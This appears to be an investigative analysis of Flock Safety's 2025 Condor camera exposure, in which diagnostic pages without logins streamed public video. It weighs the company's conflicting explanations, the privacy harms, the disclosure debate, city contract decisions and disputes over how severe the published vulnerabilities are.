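Flock first commented publicly in a reply to 404 Media, published with the article of 22 December. The company called the problem a "limited misconfiguration" on a small number of devices and said it had already corrected it. PetaPixel noted that Flock would not explain the technical cause or say how many devices were affected.

Flock gave its customers more detail than it gave the public. It contacted police in Cedar Rapids that same Monday, according to Hunter, and WPTV later used a public records request to obtain an email to police departments from Colwell, the senior vice president for customer experience. Colwell wrote that the affected units were in a standard process for checking that cameras work reliably with carriers such as Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile. Flock did not mention testing or carriers in its public post the next day.

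In its 23 December post, Flock Safety said the exposure had not affected its plate readers, audio devices or trailers. It also wrote that "No sensitive or confidential information was accessed or accessible." 404 Media had reported a day earlier that it had watched people through the cameras, so Flock's statement can be true only if none of the footage was sensitive or confidential.

Several later assurances reuse text from the post, so their agreement with it adds no evidence. The statement that Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel sent to WPTV matches one sentence of the post word for word, and Colwell's email shares another.

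WPTV also quoted an email that Langley, Flock's chief executive, sent to police on 8 December, two weeks before anyone reported the open cameras, in a way that makes it look like a reply to the exposure. Langley wrote that "Flock, and the law enforcement agencies we partner with, are under coordinated attack" from activists who want to defund the police. Van Pelt's *Flock CEO Claims Watching the Watchers is Unfair and One-Sided*, published on Have I Been Flocked, a website that campaigns against the company, includes the full text and date. Graham's *Staunton to cancel Flock Safety camera contract* gives the same date. Langley's complaint about misleading YouTube videos must therefore concern earlier work, most likely the November video on plate readers.

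The ACLU, a civil liberties group, cites reports that Langley sent the email to every police customer. Jim Williams, the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, replied that he saw local citizens worried about surveillance, not an attack, and called their campaign "democracy in action".

Langley also wrote "Flock has never been hacked. Ever." and listed the security standards the company follows. Jordan's account suggests that he found the feeds around the beginning of December. If so, some customers' cameras were probably streaming openly on the internet the day Langley wrote this, though nothing suggests he knew.

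In early January 2026 Flock returned to the subject in a blog post titled "Has Flock Been Hacked?" That web page now carries Castaldo's *Flock Security Testing 2026*, a September article about a penetration test, instead. Van Pelt's reply, also called *Has Flock Been Hacked?* (2026), quotes parts of the original post, in which Flock wrote that nobody had ever compromised its cloud and that no attacker had ever accessed or taken customer data.

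Van Pelt objects to the term "customer data". Flock's current contract, as van Pelt quotes it, excludes raw camera footage from the definition, so a stranger could download a month of video without accessing any customer data. Cedar Rapids has described its own contract as including footage, so the same download there would be a loss of customer data. The objection is fair, but there is no evidence that Flock's writers had the contract in mind. Flock's claim could be accurate even without that definition, because Jordan took video from cameras rather than from the cloud, and few people would call him an attacker. A city therefore couldn't use the claim to determine whether strangers had watched its cameras.

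Flock's later wording is narrower than Langley's. By June 2026, Flock Safety was answering the question "Was Flock Hacked?" with "No, Flock's cloud platform has not been hacked." Its example of a false claim concerned a single camera that had never been in service. That fits Castaldo's description of the plate reader in the earlier research, but not the Condor cameras, which were working on public streets.

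### How the two causes fit together

Castaldo gave Flock's fullest account on 27 March 2026. He had joined the company only at the end of 2025, so his explanation of the cause probably came from colleagues. He attributed the exposure to the carrier's change and did not mention testing. According to WPTV's summary of his email, Colwell mentioned testing but not the carrier's change.

The two explanations fit together most simply if testing determined which cameras were affected and the carrier's change made them public. Cameras in a carrier test may have had separate SIM cards or account settings. If the carrier changed the settings for that group, all of them could have become reachable at once. This would help explain why the exposed cameras were scattered across several states.

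The carrier's change can't fully explain the exposure, though, because strangers could open a connection to these cameras, which they normally can't do with a phone on the public network. Testing might explain why the cameras were reachable, since engineers sometimes want to reach a device directly from outside. This is a guess, but it would connect Colwell's account to Castaldo's better than anything Flock has published.

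The two accounts also differ in what they imply about responsibility. If Flock had entered the cameras into a test, it had a reason to check how they were connected, whereas if a carrier moved them without being asked, Flock's failure was not noticing. Castaldo writes that the carrier moved them but does not say whether Flock had requested any change.

The cameras were filming public places, including an intersection in Bakersfield and a bike path in Brookhaven. If Flock was testing them, it was running its tests on equipment that cities and businesses were using. Testing on working cameras makes some sense, because mobile reception depends on location, but it is unclear whether those customers knew.

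One account may also be wrong. Colwell wrote soon after the story broke, when engineers may still have been investigating. Castaldo had three more months, but he was defending the company and had an interest in tracing the problem to someone else's mistake. Castaldo's account is more credible on the immediate cause because it explains how a device search engine could reach cameras that are normally on a closed network. Colwell may still be right about why the problem affected so few cameras.

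Van Pelt names the carrier as Verizon in *The Column Disappeared. So Did the Explanation* and in a review of Castaldo's post, but provides no document to support this. Flock doesn't name a carrier in its public posts, and Verizon is one of three examples in WPTV's summary. This evidence isn't enough to hold any particular carrier responsible.

Flock has been just as vague about the number. It has used "very small" since December, and PetaPixel cites an estimate of at least 80,000 Flock cameras of all kinds. On those figures the 60 that 404 Media counted would be:

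60 ÷ 80,000 = 0.075%

Fewer than one in a thousand of Flock's 80,000 cameras were exposed, so it is fair to call the number very small for the company as a whole. But the 80,000 includes plate readers, which the error did not affect, so the share of Condor cameras exposed must have been higher. A town also can't use a percentage to find out whether its own cameras were exposed. When the Dallas Observer asked whether any cameras in North Texas were exposed, Flock declined to say and repeated that the number was very small.

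Flock wrote in December that the page was "temporarily accessible", and Castaldo wrote that the exposure lasted "a short amount of time" in 2025. Neither gave a start or end date. The carrier presumably has a record of when it changed the settings, so Flock could probably find out when the exposure began, even if it can't find out who was watching.

### The missing protections and the repairs

The carrier's change can explain why the private network no longer protected the diagnostic page, but not why the page had no login. Flock was responsible for requiring one, and Castaldo acknowledges that the company had to modify the page so that technicians would need a username and password.

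In the same post, Castaldo compares good security to an onion with many layers. Van Pelt answers that the diagnostic page was more like a banana, with one layer that anyone could peel away. The criticism is fair. Castaldo says Flock uses "threat modeling" when it designs a product, which the post describes as asking structured "what if" questions. One such question would be what happens if the private network fails. If anyone had asked that about this page, a password would have been a simple safeguard.

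Van Pelt also argues that Verizon employees would have had access to the video even if the network had been set up correctly. This goes too far, because working for a carrier does not give someone a connection to every customer's private network. There is also no sign that any employee watched a camera. The underlying point is sound, however, since a private network limits where requests can come from without checking who makes them.

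Flock may have left out the login so that technicians would not have to look up a password. Castaldo says the page was meant for someone physically present, but Flock could have limited it to devices connected to the camera on site. There was also little reason to put a month of recordings on the page, since a few minutes of footage would show a technician that the camera was pointed the right way and saving video.

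PetaPixel reports that the streams were also unencrypted. Jordan told Koebler that this contradicted Flock's promise that all its data is encrypted. Koebler replied that the lack of encryption made no practical difference, because encryption is useless if the company gives everyone the link. He was right about these cameras, because encryption stops someone from reading video as it passes between two computers but does not stop a page from showing the video to its visitors.

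Castaldo writes that Flock has since built a way to detect such a network change, which implies that it had no reliable way before. He also lists continuous scanning of Flock's infrastructure in the post as part of the company's normal work. That scanning may have covered only the cloud and other addresses the company already knew about, while the cameras appeared at new addresses belonging to a carrier.

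Castaldo reports that Flock worked with the carrier to correct the network settings, then added the login and the new detection. These are the right repairs for the failure he describes, and the login matters most because it would still protect the cameras if a carrier repeated the mistake. In December, Flock had already written about sending "security updates" to the affected cameras. Those updates may have been the login, since correcting a carrier's settings would not normally require new software on the camera, but Castaldo does not say when the login was added.

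He also doesn't say whether each camera has its own password. If they all share one, anyone who learned it could open every diagnostic page they could reach. The penetration test that Castaldo described in September included PTZ cameras, but his public summary does not mention the diagnostic page.

### Whether viewers saw only what a passer-by could see

Flock's main argument about harm was that the cameras filmed public places. In December, it described the video as "comparable to what can be observed from a public roadway". In March, Castaldo said, "You'd see nothing more than what you'd see standing directly under the camera".

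Flock's explanation has some merit. Many of the known feeds showed places that anyone could enter, and much of the footage was of people parking, shopping or walking dogs. Someone who watched a wide shot of a Bakersfield intersection for a minute learned about as much as a person standing there would.

The comparison is weaker for a pool or an apartment complex, both among the places 404 Media found, because a driver on the road can't necessarily see into either.

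Flock's explanation also doesn't account for the cameras' zoom. If the cameras have roughly the half-mile range Flock claimed in its police webinar, a viewer could see far more than a person standing under the pole could. Someone there in person would have had to look over the rollerblader's shoulder to see his phone screen, and he would probably have noticed.

People in public rely heavily on being able to notice who is watching them. The man on the playground swings could look around for other people, but he had no way to know whether someone in another state was watching.

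The Cedar Rapids feed is the hardest for Flock to explain. Van Pelt says the public stream of a mental health check there showed a man going into an ambulance. An officer could have asked bystanders to step back, but not people watching online. A recording of someone's medical emergency seems to be "sensitive" information even though it happened on a street.

The argument fails completely for the archive, because nobody standing under a camera can see what happened there three weeks ago. A stranger trying to learn the routine of the woman on the forest trail in person would have had to wait there night after night and risk being recognized. Law Officer reports that Jordan also linked a face in the footage to professional, medical and financial details within minutes. That claim depends on Jordan's word, but it shows why a clear recording can reveal more than a glance in the street.

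Flock's customers do not treat the video as public. Nieland reports that the Cedar Rapids police department's statement on the exposure cited internal rules about which employees may use the feeds and when. Such rules would be hard to explain if the feeds showed only what anyone could see from the sidewalk.

### Whether Jordan should have told Flock first

Security researchers usually report a problem to the company privately and allow time for a repair before they publish, so that criminals don't learn about the problem while it still exists. Flock runs a program that pays for such reports. Castaldo complains that Jordan sent the company nothing before releasing his video and instead "chose to conceal" the discovery while he traveled to a camera, filmed himself and edited the footage.

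The evidence seems to mostly support Castaldo. Jordan's account implies that he knew about the open cameras for a few weeks before he published, and van Pelt, who defends him, recalls that Jordan sent Flock nothing in advance. Law Officer reports that Jordan "reached out to Flock" and introduces the company's response, but the article doesn't include one. The line may refer to an earlier exchange about plate readers, or to 404 Media's request for comment.

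Castaldo dates the video to January 2026, but it was released on 22 December 2025. His complaint makes sense only with the correct date, because by January Flock had closed the feeds, notified customers and published its statement, so a video released then could not have put anyone at risk.

Van Pelt defends Jordan's silence by citing Flock's handling of flaws in its plate readers that Gaines reported in early 2025. According to van Pelt, Flock neither fixed them nor told its customers for months, and a second private report would have given it a chance to hide a second problem. Castaldo, however, writes that Flock's own team already knew of every finding and had either fixed it or scheduled the work for the rest of 2025, and that all the flaws were of low severity. Flock Safety (2025) published a response to Gaines's research on 6 November, a day after his paper came out.

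Castaldo's later writing partly supports van Pelt. In September 2026 he announced a protection for older plate readers that fixed a publicly reported flaw. The flaw had let someone with a stolen camera access the images stored on it. If it was one of the flaws Gaines reported, as seems likely, Flock did not finish the work on the schedule Castaldo had described.

Slow repairs to the plate readers are a weak reason for not warning Flock about the Condor cameras. A flaw in a device's software can take months to fix, but a company can close an open web page within days of learning about it. Jordan could have saved his recordings, told Flock and published nearly the same story a little later. An early warning would probably have meant fewer days on the open internet for the children on the playground, which seems to contradict Van Pelt's argument that anyone who wanted to minimize harm would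 have done what Jordan did.

Fear of legal trouble is a better defense. Jordan told Koebler that he considers Flock extremely litigious, and suggested that other people might have found the cameras and been afraid to report them. Castaldo's post would not reassure them, because he cites the federal computer crime law when discussing the November video and accuses a researcher of obtaining a plate reader illegally, though van Pelt sees no evidence of this. In a post the month before, Castaldo (2026) had praised professional testers for having "the credentials, insurance, and legal accountability" to do such work responsibly. An independent YouTuber may have none of that protection. An anonymous tip might have reduced the risk, but it would have left Jordan with no proof that he had warned anyone.

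Flock heard about the exposed cameras before the public did. It answered 404 Media in time for the article of 22 December, by which time it said the problem was fixed. The reporters therefore gave the company some notice, even if Jordan did not. Castaldo does not mention this notice, and its length is unknown because 404 Media has not published the date of its first question. Flock may also have found the problem itself a little earlier. It wrote on 23 December that it had "recently identified" the issue, but did not say how.

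## What cities and public records show

Flock said it notified affected customers directly, but it never published a list of them. The affected cities can be identified only from what cities have said and the records they have released. Cedar Rapids appears to be the only city that has publicly confirmed that one of its cameras was exposed. The exposure also came up in Dunwoody, Georgia, and Berkeley, California, while both cities were deciding whether to buy more from Flock.

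### Cedar Rapids

Cedar Rapids's Condor cameras were less than six months old. *Cedar Rapids installs new downtown security cameras* (Andersen, 2025) reported at the end of July that workers had put up five of them and that police expected to have them running within days. The cameras do not read license plates, and the police department keeps their footage for 30 days, which is about as far back as outsiders could view in the archive.

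Two of the five cameras are on Second Avenue. Hunter says the mental health check Jordan watched was on the same avenue, so one of those two was probably exposed, though a camera on a cross street may also have a view of the avenue.

Flock told police about the problem on Monday, 22 December, the day that 404 Media and Jordan published. By Wednesday the department had issued a press release. According to Nieland, the department confirmed that the error affected at least one downtown camera and relayed Flock's assurance that safeguards would prevent further unauthorized access. The department also said that the camera system "continues to add value" to public safety and directed residents to an online portal about the equipment.

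Neither Nieland nor Hunter reports any comment from the city on the mental health check, or says whether anyone told the person involved that strangers could have watched. The city may not have known which incidents were visible, but once Flock told it which cameras and days were affected, it could have used the dates and locations of its emergency calls to work out which ones happened in front of an exposed camera.

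The Cedar Rapids cameras also complicate Flock's explanation that the affected units were in a test with mobile carriers. Cedar Rapids Police Department's *CRPD Public Safety Camera System*, a report on the second quarter of 2025, describes the five cameras as "entering service following a testing phase". That phase ended months before Jordan found the feeds. Either Flock later put at least one working police camera into a separate test, or its explanation does not apply to Cedar Rapids.

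### Brookhaven and Bakersfield

404 Media obtained Flock's contracts with cities for Condor cameras. Such contracts can show what a city bought, but not which of its cameras were exposed online. At least two cameras in Brookhaven were exposed, since a man on rollerblades appeared on two of the open feeds.

It is uncertain who owned the two cameras in Bakersfield. Both were on traffic signals, which suggests that a public body at least permitted them, but one overlooked a business park and the other a shopping mall, and private businesses also buy Condors. Atlas of Surveillance's *Bakersfield Police Department*, an entry in a public database of police technology, records that the department bought 21 Flock plate readers in 2021 and signed a $308,700 contract for 37 more in 2023. The entry lists no Condors, but it covers only plate readers, so the omission is little evidence of whether the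 police have any.

Neither the city nor its police appear to have commented publicly on the exposure. Police did defend their Flock cameras in August 2026, in KERO's *How Bakersfield police say Flock cameras are actually being used*. Lt. Christopher Bagby said the system records a plate at one place and time and "has no idea where you're going", a description that fits a plate reader but not a Condor.

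A second police representative, Jody Badesha, told KERO that "unarchived video and license plate data" are deleted after 30 days. The mention of video suggests that the department has more than plate readers, but Badesha did not say which cameras record the video.

### Other customers

WPTV asked police agencies on Florida's Treasure Coast whether the error had affected them. Vero Beach police said they had the cameras, at $3,000 each, but were not involved. They did not answer questions about how they had checked Flock's security. Every other municipality declined to say whether it used the cameras or was affected.

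Those refusals are weak evidence, because some agencies in the area had earlier refused to tell the station how many plate readers they had and may simply not discuss their equipment. Residents still have no way to find out whether strangers could watch them.

Customers that received a notice from Flock were not necessarily affected. At least one police department received Colwell's email, but Flock may have written to departments whose cameras were never exposed. Dunwoody told its security reviewers that it received an incident notice at 12:34 p.m. on 23 December, the day of Flock's public statement. Nothing in the city's review indicates that any Dunwoody camera was exposed.

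Public records also show little about private customers. A records request could show whether New York City's transportation department received a notice about the camera at its parking lot, but stores and apartment complexes have no similar duty to release their emails. Several of the feeds that 404 Media described showed such places.

### Dunwoody

Dunwoody is an Atlanta suburb about ten miles from the Brookhaven bike path. One resident, Jason Hunyar, watched Jordan's video and recognized a trail he had walked with his wife. He found it "very unnerving" and began contacting council members, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody City Council votes to defer Flock contract over data use concerns* (2026).

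On 23 February 2026 the council was due to vote on a 12-month contract for Flock's 911 dispatch software. Council member Catherine Lautenbacher asked about the live streams from the path. Kerry McCormack, a public relations manager for Flock, blamed the cameras' mobile carrier, Verizon Wireless, and said, in the outlet's paraphrase, that the company had "proactively" published a blog post about the problem.

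Flock's post came out a day after 404 Media's article, so "proactively" is generous. The reference to Verizon is more interesting because Flock doesn't name the carrier in its public posts. If the paraphrase is accurate, a company representative had named Verizon at a public meeting a month before Castaldo described the carrier's mistake. Verizon is therefore the likely carrier, though its own account is missing.

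Council members also raised concerns about Flock's use of customer data to train AI, the 1,864 outside agencies with which Dunwoody shared camera data, and contract terms that Flock had changed a week earlier. They voted unanimously to wait while the city's lawyers and security staff met with the company. Later in the same meeting, they approved an agreement that included a second Flock drone.

Dunwoody City Council's *Dunwoody council meeting agenda packet* (2026) for 23 March included the staff's review. The *Dunwoody Flock security assessment matrix* scores Flock's answers by color. Flock said it had had no breach in the past three years, and the reviewers marked this answer red, writing that the widely reported camera exposure of December 2025 "should have been mentioned at a minimum". The only other red answer was about how permanently Flock deletes data.

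Many of the green scores rely on Flock's own statements. For example, the reviewers gave penetration testing a green mark but noted that they had not had time to read all of the reports. Have I Been Flocked's *April 13, 2026 — Dunwoody, GA City Council Meeting* (2026) calls the assessment "severely flawed". The red mark is still good evidence that the city considered the exposure a security incident that Flock should have disclosed when asked.

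The council postponed the decision again in March so the two sides could draft a new master agreement. Before the next meeting, Hunyar obtained records showing that Flock employees had viewed cameras at a Jewish community center, including ones in a gymnastics room and at a pool. Flock said the city had authorized selected employees to demonstrate its products. The employees used Flock's own system, so this was a separate problem from the exposed Condors. Rough Draft Atlanta (2026) reports that several speakers raised it at the April meeting.

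On 13 April the council unanimously approved the agreement, along with the $15,000 dispatch contract and a $200,000 drone program. Thirteen of the 15 people who spoke opposed Flock, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026). Mayor Lynn Deutsch said Flock would no longer use the city for demonstrations. Under the new terms, city leaders decide whether federal agencies receive any of the city's data, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Dunwoody sets 'guardrails' for Flock surveillance cameras use*.

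The fuller local reporting suggests that Jordan's video prompted a resident to act and a council member to ask questions, but that security was one of several reasons the council delayed its vote. The city used the delay to negotiate better terms. Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026) gives the exposure more weight, reporting that the council delayed its vote after Jordan showed city leaders how he could "hack into the camera system".

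### What Flock has to report

Dunwoody's review also found that Flock's earlier duty to report breaches was unclear. The police could not confirm how quickly their contract required Flock to tell them about a breach. Flock said 72 hours, but the reviewers could not establish what Flock counted as a breach.

The new contract, Flock Safety's *Master Services Agreement* with the city, is much clearer. It defines customer data to include all images, audio and video that Flock's equipment captures. Flock must report any actual or reasonably suspected unauthorized access to that data, and any loss of control over "camera systems" or "recording systems". Flock would have to report an exposed Condor even if nobody could prove that a stranger had watched its feed.

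Flock has to give notice within 72 hours of discovering the incident. If the same clause had applied in Cedar Rapids, the notice of 22 December would have been on time only if Flock had discovered the problem on or after 19 December. Flock has not published the date of discovery. The clause also would not have required notice during the weeks when Jordan apparently knew about the cameras and Flock did not.

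The agreement requires Flock to pay for investigation, repairs and legally required notices if it caused the incident by failing to maintain the required safeguards. Those safeguards include "access controls" and "authentication procedures", where applicable, so a diagnostic page without a login would probably count as a failure to maintain them. Flock could still argue that the carrier caused the exposure.

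A city may also be limited in what it can recover from Flock. In *The Dunwoody Drone Deal*, van Pelt writes that Dunwoody's agreement with Flock caps the company's liability at what the city paid in the previous twelve months. Dunwoody paid for its drone program in advance, and van Pelt calculates that the cap for that program therefore falls to zero in the second year.

Police contracts also often refer to the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) policy, which protects information from the FBI's criminal justice systems, such as fingerprints, criminal histories and records of wanted people. The policy requires those who handle that information to report security incidents. Ordinary video of a park or street does not come from those systems, so an open Condor feed probably wouldn't fall under the policy. It might if the page also displayed police records, such as an alert that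 a passing driver was wanted, but nobody has reported seeing such records on the diagnostic pages.

State breach laws are unlikely to require anyone to report an exposed camera. They generally cover a person's name combined with details such as a Social Security or bank account number, and footage of an unnamed person on a swing contains neither. For most cities, then, any duty to report depends on the wording of the contract.

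### Berkeley

Berkeley chose Condor before anyone knew about the exposure. An earlier vendor had run into technical problems, according to City of Berkeley's *Contract* (2025), and the city council approved the switch to Flock in March 2025. A year later, the police wanted to put Condors, drones, private camera feeds and their existing plate readers under one agreement. City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026) reports 52 plate readers already in use.

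On 18 March 2026 Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, a civilian oversight body, asked the council to delay a plan that included 16 Condor cameras. Its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) mentions that researchers had found 67 Flock cameras streaming without passwords, but dates the discovery to January 2026, a month too late. The exposure takes up one sentence of the eight-page letter, which is mostly about outside agencies searching license plate data and the terms of the contract.

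Some of those terms would matter after an exposure. The board calculated that the proposed agreement capped Flock's liability at about $65,000 to $80,000 per program. The city could leave early only if Flock committed a "material breach" and did not fix it within 30 days, or if the company failed. Because a missing login is quick to fix, Berkeley might have had no right to leave under those terms even if all 16 of its cameras had been streaming to the public.

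The council did not vote on 24 March as planned. The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley delays controversial Flock vote to June 2* (2026) reports hours of nearly unanimous public opposition, much of it about immigration enforcement. The council returned to the matter on 7 May, before the 2 June date in that headline, and heard 156 speakers.

Berkeley City Council's *Annotated Agenda* (2026) records that members voted eight to one to drop the combined agreement. They then voted five to four to extend the plate reader contract for 12 months, at a cost of up to $200,000, and to ask the city manager to seek competing bids for the rest, including the Condors. They also asked staff to explore a penalty of $290,000 for each violation of the plate reader contract, roughly four times the liability cap that the board had criticized.

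Berkeley's council approved an amended policy for using fixed cameras, and the recorded decision does not exclude Flock from bidding. At the prices in the agenda, the 16 Condors would have cost up to $310,000 over four years, or about $4,800 per camera each year.

The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026) reports that members mostly cited trust, immigration and data sharing to explain their votes. It does not mention the exposed cameras. It paraphrases Trevor Chandler of Flock as saying that the company had fixed its data-sharing problems in 2025, mostly in August, and had had no new breaches. The Condor exposure came in December, so this was accurate only if "breaches" meant improper data sharing. Dunwoody's reviewers had the same difficulty with the word.

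The exposure was thus one of many arguments put to Berkeley's council, and there is no evidence that it changed a vote. There is even less reason to think it caused the wave of cancellations elsewhere. Mountain View, California, ended its contract two months after 404 Media's article, but the Accountability Board's letter attributes the decision to settings that let outside agencies search the city's plate-reader data. The police chief had shut off all 30 readers after finding those settings. Axios likewise attributes other cities' decisions to concerns about privacy and immigration enforcement.

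### The case for the cameras

Supporters argue that losing the cameras would also put people at risk. Berkeley council member Rashi Kesarwani said she worried as much about a violent criminal escaping as about a data breach. Brent Blackaby, who proposed the compromise, cited more than 161 cases in which plate readers had helped police, contributing to 83 arrests.

Bagby told KERO that about half of Bakersfield's homicide cases since the department expanded its use of plate readers had some connection to the system. In Dunwoody, Deutsch said of Flock's products, "It's reduced our crime rate." The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) also reported that police in surrounding DeKalb County credited Flock with helping find a man suspected of killing two women and wounding a third person overnight.

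These examples show that police use the technology in serious cases, but not how many of those cases they would have solved without it. Bagby acknowledged that officers could probably solve many crimes without plate readers, and said the main benefit was speed. A fall in a city's crime rate can also have many causes. Cecilia Lunaparra, who voted against the extension in Berkeley, said she had seen no proof that Flock deters crime.

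Most of this evidence also concerns plate readers, which the error did not affect. The case for Condor relies more on what police expect from it. In Belle Isle, Florida, a city request to buy 13 Condors for $52,000 a year lists expected benefits including better coverage of parks and boat ramps, safer officers and more solved cases. According to the document, officers could also see vehicle information and live video in one place. Nieland reports that law enforcement generally makes a similar case, arguing that the technology can record crucial evidence officers might otherwise miss.

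Those benefits are plausible, because video can show an assault that a photograph of a license plate cannot. The cameras could also have been much more secure without losing those benefits, since requiring a login on the diagnostic page would not have made a Condor less useful to police. Denis Shortal, a former mayor of Dunwoody and the only speaker to support Flock at the April meeting, similarly called it "a good system in principle" and said there must be some way to fix the problems residents saw.

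## Whether the failure was isolated

Flock's December post, as 404 Media later quoted it on its podcast, called the exposure an "isolated configuration issue" and "not indicative of a broader or ongoing concern". The first phrase describes only this event and is fairly easy to defend, because no published account describes another group of Flock cameras streaming to the internet, and Castaldo traces this exposure to a single change by a mobile carrier.

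The evidence for the second phrase, which is about the company's security in general, is much weaker. The carrier's error exposed video only because the diagnostic page had no login, and a public vulnerability record had already described a missing login in other Flock products. Independent researchers and Flock's own testers have also found many other weaknesses. Still, Flock has more than 20 security engineers and hires outside testers, so Have I Been Flocked goes too far in calling the exposure a symptom of having "no organizational controls in place".

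### Gaines's white paper

Gaines had been examining Flock equipment for months before Jordan found the open cameras. He published his collected results in *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem* (Gaines, 2025) on 5 November, almost seven weeks before the Condor story. He studied license plate readers, gunshot detectors and the compute boxes that run AI software for them, but he did not study Condor.

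The first version reported 45 vulnerabilities, and a revision by Gaines six days later raised the total to 51. Twenty-two of the 51 had a number in CVE, a public register of known security flaws, and another eight were waiting for one. A CVE number makes a flaw easier to track but does not mean the flaw is serious.

Other counts are lower. The tracking page *Flock Safety Vulnerabilities* lists 15 published records, none of them in the US government's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Van Pelt says Flock registered only four. These figures can all be right, because Flock itself submitted four types of weakness in spring 2025, and a flaw can receive a number before anyone publishes its record.

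Gaines found problems with logins, encryption and the basic design of the devices. Some were in hardware connections that engineers use for testing, and others were in startup settings, outdated components or Flock's own apps.

Gaines obtained the devices through resale marketplaces. Castaldo writes that the researcher "illicitly acquired" a plate reader, but gives no evidence of a theft. Flock has some reason for suspicion because it normally keeps ownership of the devices it installs, so a reseller may have had no right to sell one. That would not show that Gaines knew this or broke the law. Jordan said in his November video that, as far as he knew, all the hardware in it was legally acquired.

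Castaldo also argues that the plate reader had never been in service and had missed automatic updates that would have fixed most of the problems. A fact sheet Flock Safety gave a city likewise describes one older camera that had never connected to the company's system. This is a reasonable objection to tests on that camera, and Jordan acknowledged that his devices might differ from those on the street. But one outdated plate reader cannot explain the flaws Gaines also found in gunshot detectors and compute boxes.

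### A missing login before the Condor case

One of the registered flaws closely resembles the Condor failure. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59403* (2025) describes software that handles the camera feed on two plate reader models and a compute box. Anyone who could reach the software could use its administrative functions without logging in. MITRE, which runs the register, published the record on 2 October, more than eleven weeks before 404 Media's article.

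The record does not show that Condor had the same flaw, but a connection is possible because Gaines has said that Condors rely on separate computer boxes. Flock's December post rules out plate readers, audio devices and trailers but does not mention the boxes. If the exposed Condors used the box in MITRE's record, the same software may have produced their open diagnostic pages. Nobody appears to have confirmed this, and Flock may have left the boxes out only because customers do not think of them as separate products.

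Even if the software was different, the record was a good reason for Flock to look for missing logins elsewhere. If Flock had checked its other cameras in October, it would probably have found the Condor page and could have added a password before Jordan came across the feeds.

Flock also accidentally exposed internal material in a case that did not involve cameras on poles. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* describes the exposed training documents and a panel, also exposed, that tracked the work of people labeling footage for Flock's AI. The cause may have been quite different from the Condor error, but in both cases outsiders could see a tool that Flock had meant for its own workers.

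### The dispute over severity

Flock first responded publicly to Gaines's research in its *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert*, dated 5 May 2025. The company listed four types of weakness: an enabled debug interface, built-in credentials, built-in connection details and readable code. It called them immaterial and said it saw no need at that time to "remediate devices currently deployed".

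In the next sentence, Flock promised to address the same weaknesses with remote updates and better factory settings. Perhaps it meant that it would update the software but not replace installed hardware. That reading would also fit Castaldo's later claim that Flock had fixed every finding or scheduled the work for 2025. Van Pelt quotes Gaines's paper as saying that Flock had not confirmed whether it had fixed or planned to fix any of the reported issues.

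The May alert and the public vulnerability records for the plate readers, which appeared in June, count against van Pelt's claim that Flock disclosed nothing until November. Van Pelt's claim about direct notice is better supported, because the Iowa Department of Public Safety confirmed that Flock had not notified it. A police department could easily miss a post on a company blog.

Flock Safety responded to the full white paper on 6 November, writing that an attacker would need physical access to a device and detailed knowledge of its hardware, and that customers did not need to do anything. In March Castaldo accepted that the findings were "legitimate" but rated them all as low severity and put the risk to customers at "near zero".

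Castaldo does not name the scale he used. Van Pelt argues that many of the findings would be high severity under the Justice Department's framework. The published scores that are easiest to compare use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10:

| Weakness | Equipment | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code stored in readable form | Plate readers | 2.0 | Low |
| Secret left readable in an app | Plate readers and compute boxes | 6.2 | Medium |
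| Poorly protected debug interface | Plate readers | 6.4 | Medium |
| Encryption key built into an app | Plate reader software | 9.8 | Critical |

The catalog of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the low score in *CVE-2025-47824* (2025) and the two medium scores in *CVE-2025-47822* (2025) and *CVE-2025-59406*. Vuln Today, another tracking site, gives the critical score. Flock's scored records average 5.6, in the medium range, according to *Flock Safety Vulnerabilities*.

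Castaldo's description of every finding as low severity therefore does not match the public ratings. Flock can still argue that a medium flaw creates little risk in practice. A flaw that requires touching the device scores lower, but the basic score does not account for the camera's mounting height or other protections.

The 9.8 is harder to reconcile with Flock's statement that all the flaws in the paper required physical access, because a score that high normally means an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without logging in. Whoever scored it may have assumed the worst because the public description gave little detail. Either way, one very high score does not establish van Pelt's claim about many of the findings.

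Critics also doubt that physical access is much of an obstacle. Have I Been Flocked's *Federal Insecurity* says an attacker would need only "YouTube and a ladder". That understates the work of taking apart an unfamiliar device, but plate readers stand beside public roads, often unattended.

Critics got better evidence from a theft in 2026. Cox (2026), in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*, reported in September that hackers had taken down a plate reader and copied nearly all its data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Why just destroy them*, an encryption key they found on the device unlocked much of its video and images, though much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) also reports 1.6 million images, which is hard to reconcile with Flock's assurance that its plate readers keep footage only briefly.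 A former Secret Service cybercrime expert cited in Sinkewicz (2026), *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive*, said the theft did not appear to have compromised Flock's cloud.

All of this evidence concerns plate readers, whereas people could watch the exposed Condors without physical access to them. But the Condor case shows a problem with relying on physical access when rating other flaws. Flock had designed the diagnostic page for a technician standing near the camera, and after the network change people could open it from hundreds of miles away. A missing login that seems minor on a closed network can become serious once the network is open. Flock's low ratings therefore depend on how well the network protects the devices.

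### Stolen customer passwords

On 3 November 2025, a few weeks before the Condor story, Wyden and Krishnamoorthi (2025), a Democratic senator and a Democratic representative, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Flock's security over a different problem. They objected that Flock did not require police to use multi-factor authentication, which adds a second check, such as a code from an app, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to sign in.

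Congressional staff searched a public tool from the security company Hudson Rock and found that malware had stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts. Jordan also gave the lawmakers a screenshot from a Russian-language crime forum where someone seemed to be selling Flock accounts. The letter does not say that a criminal signed in with any of these passwords.

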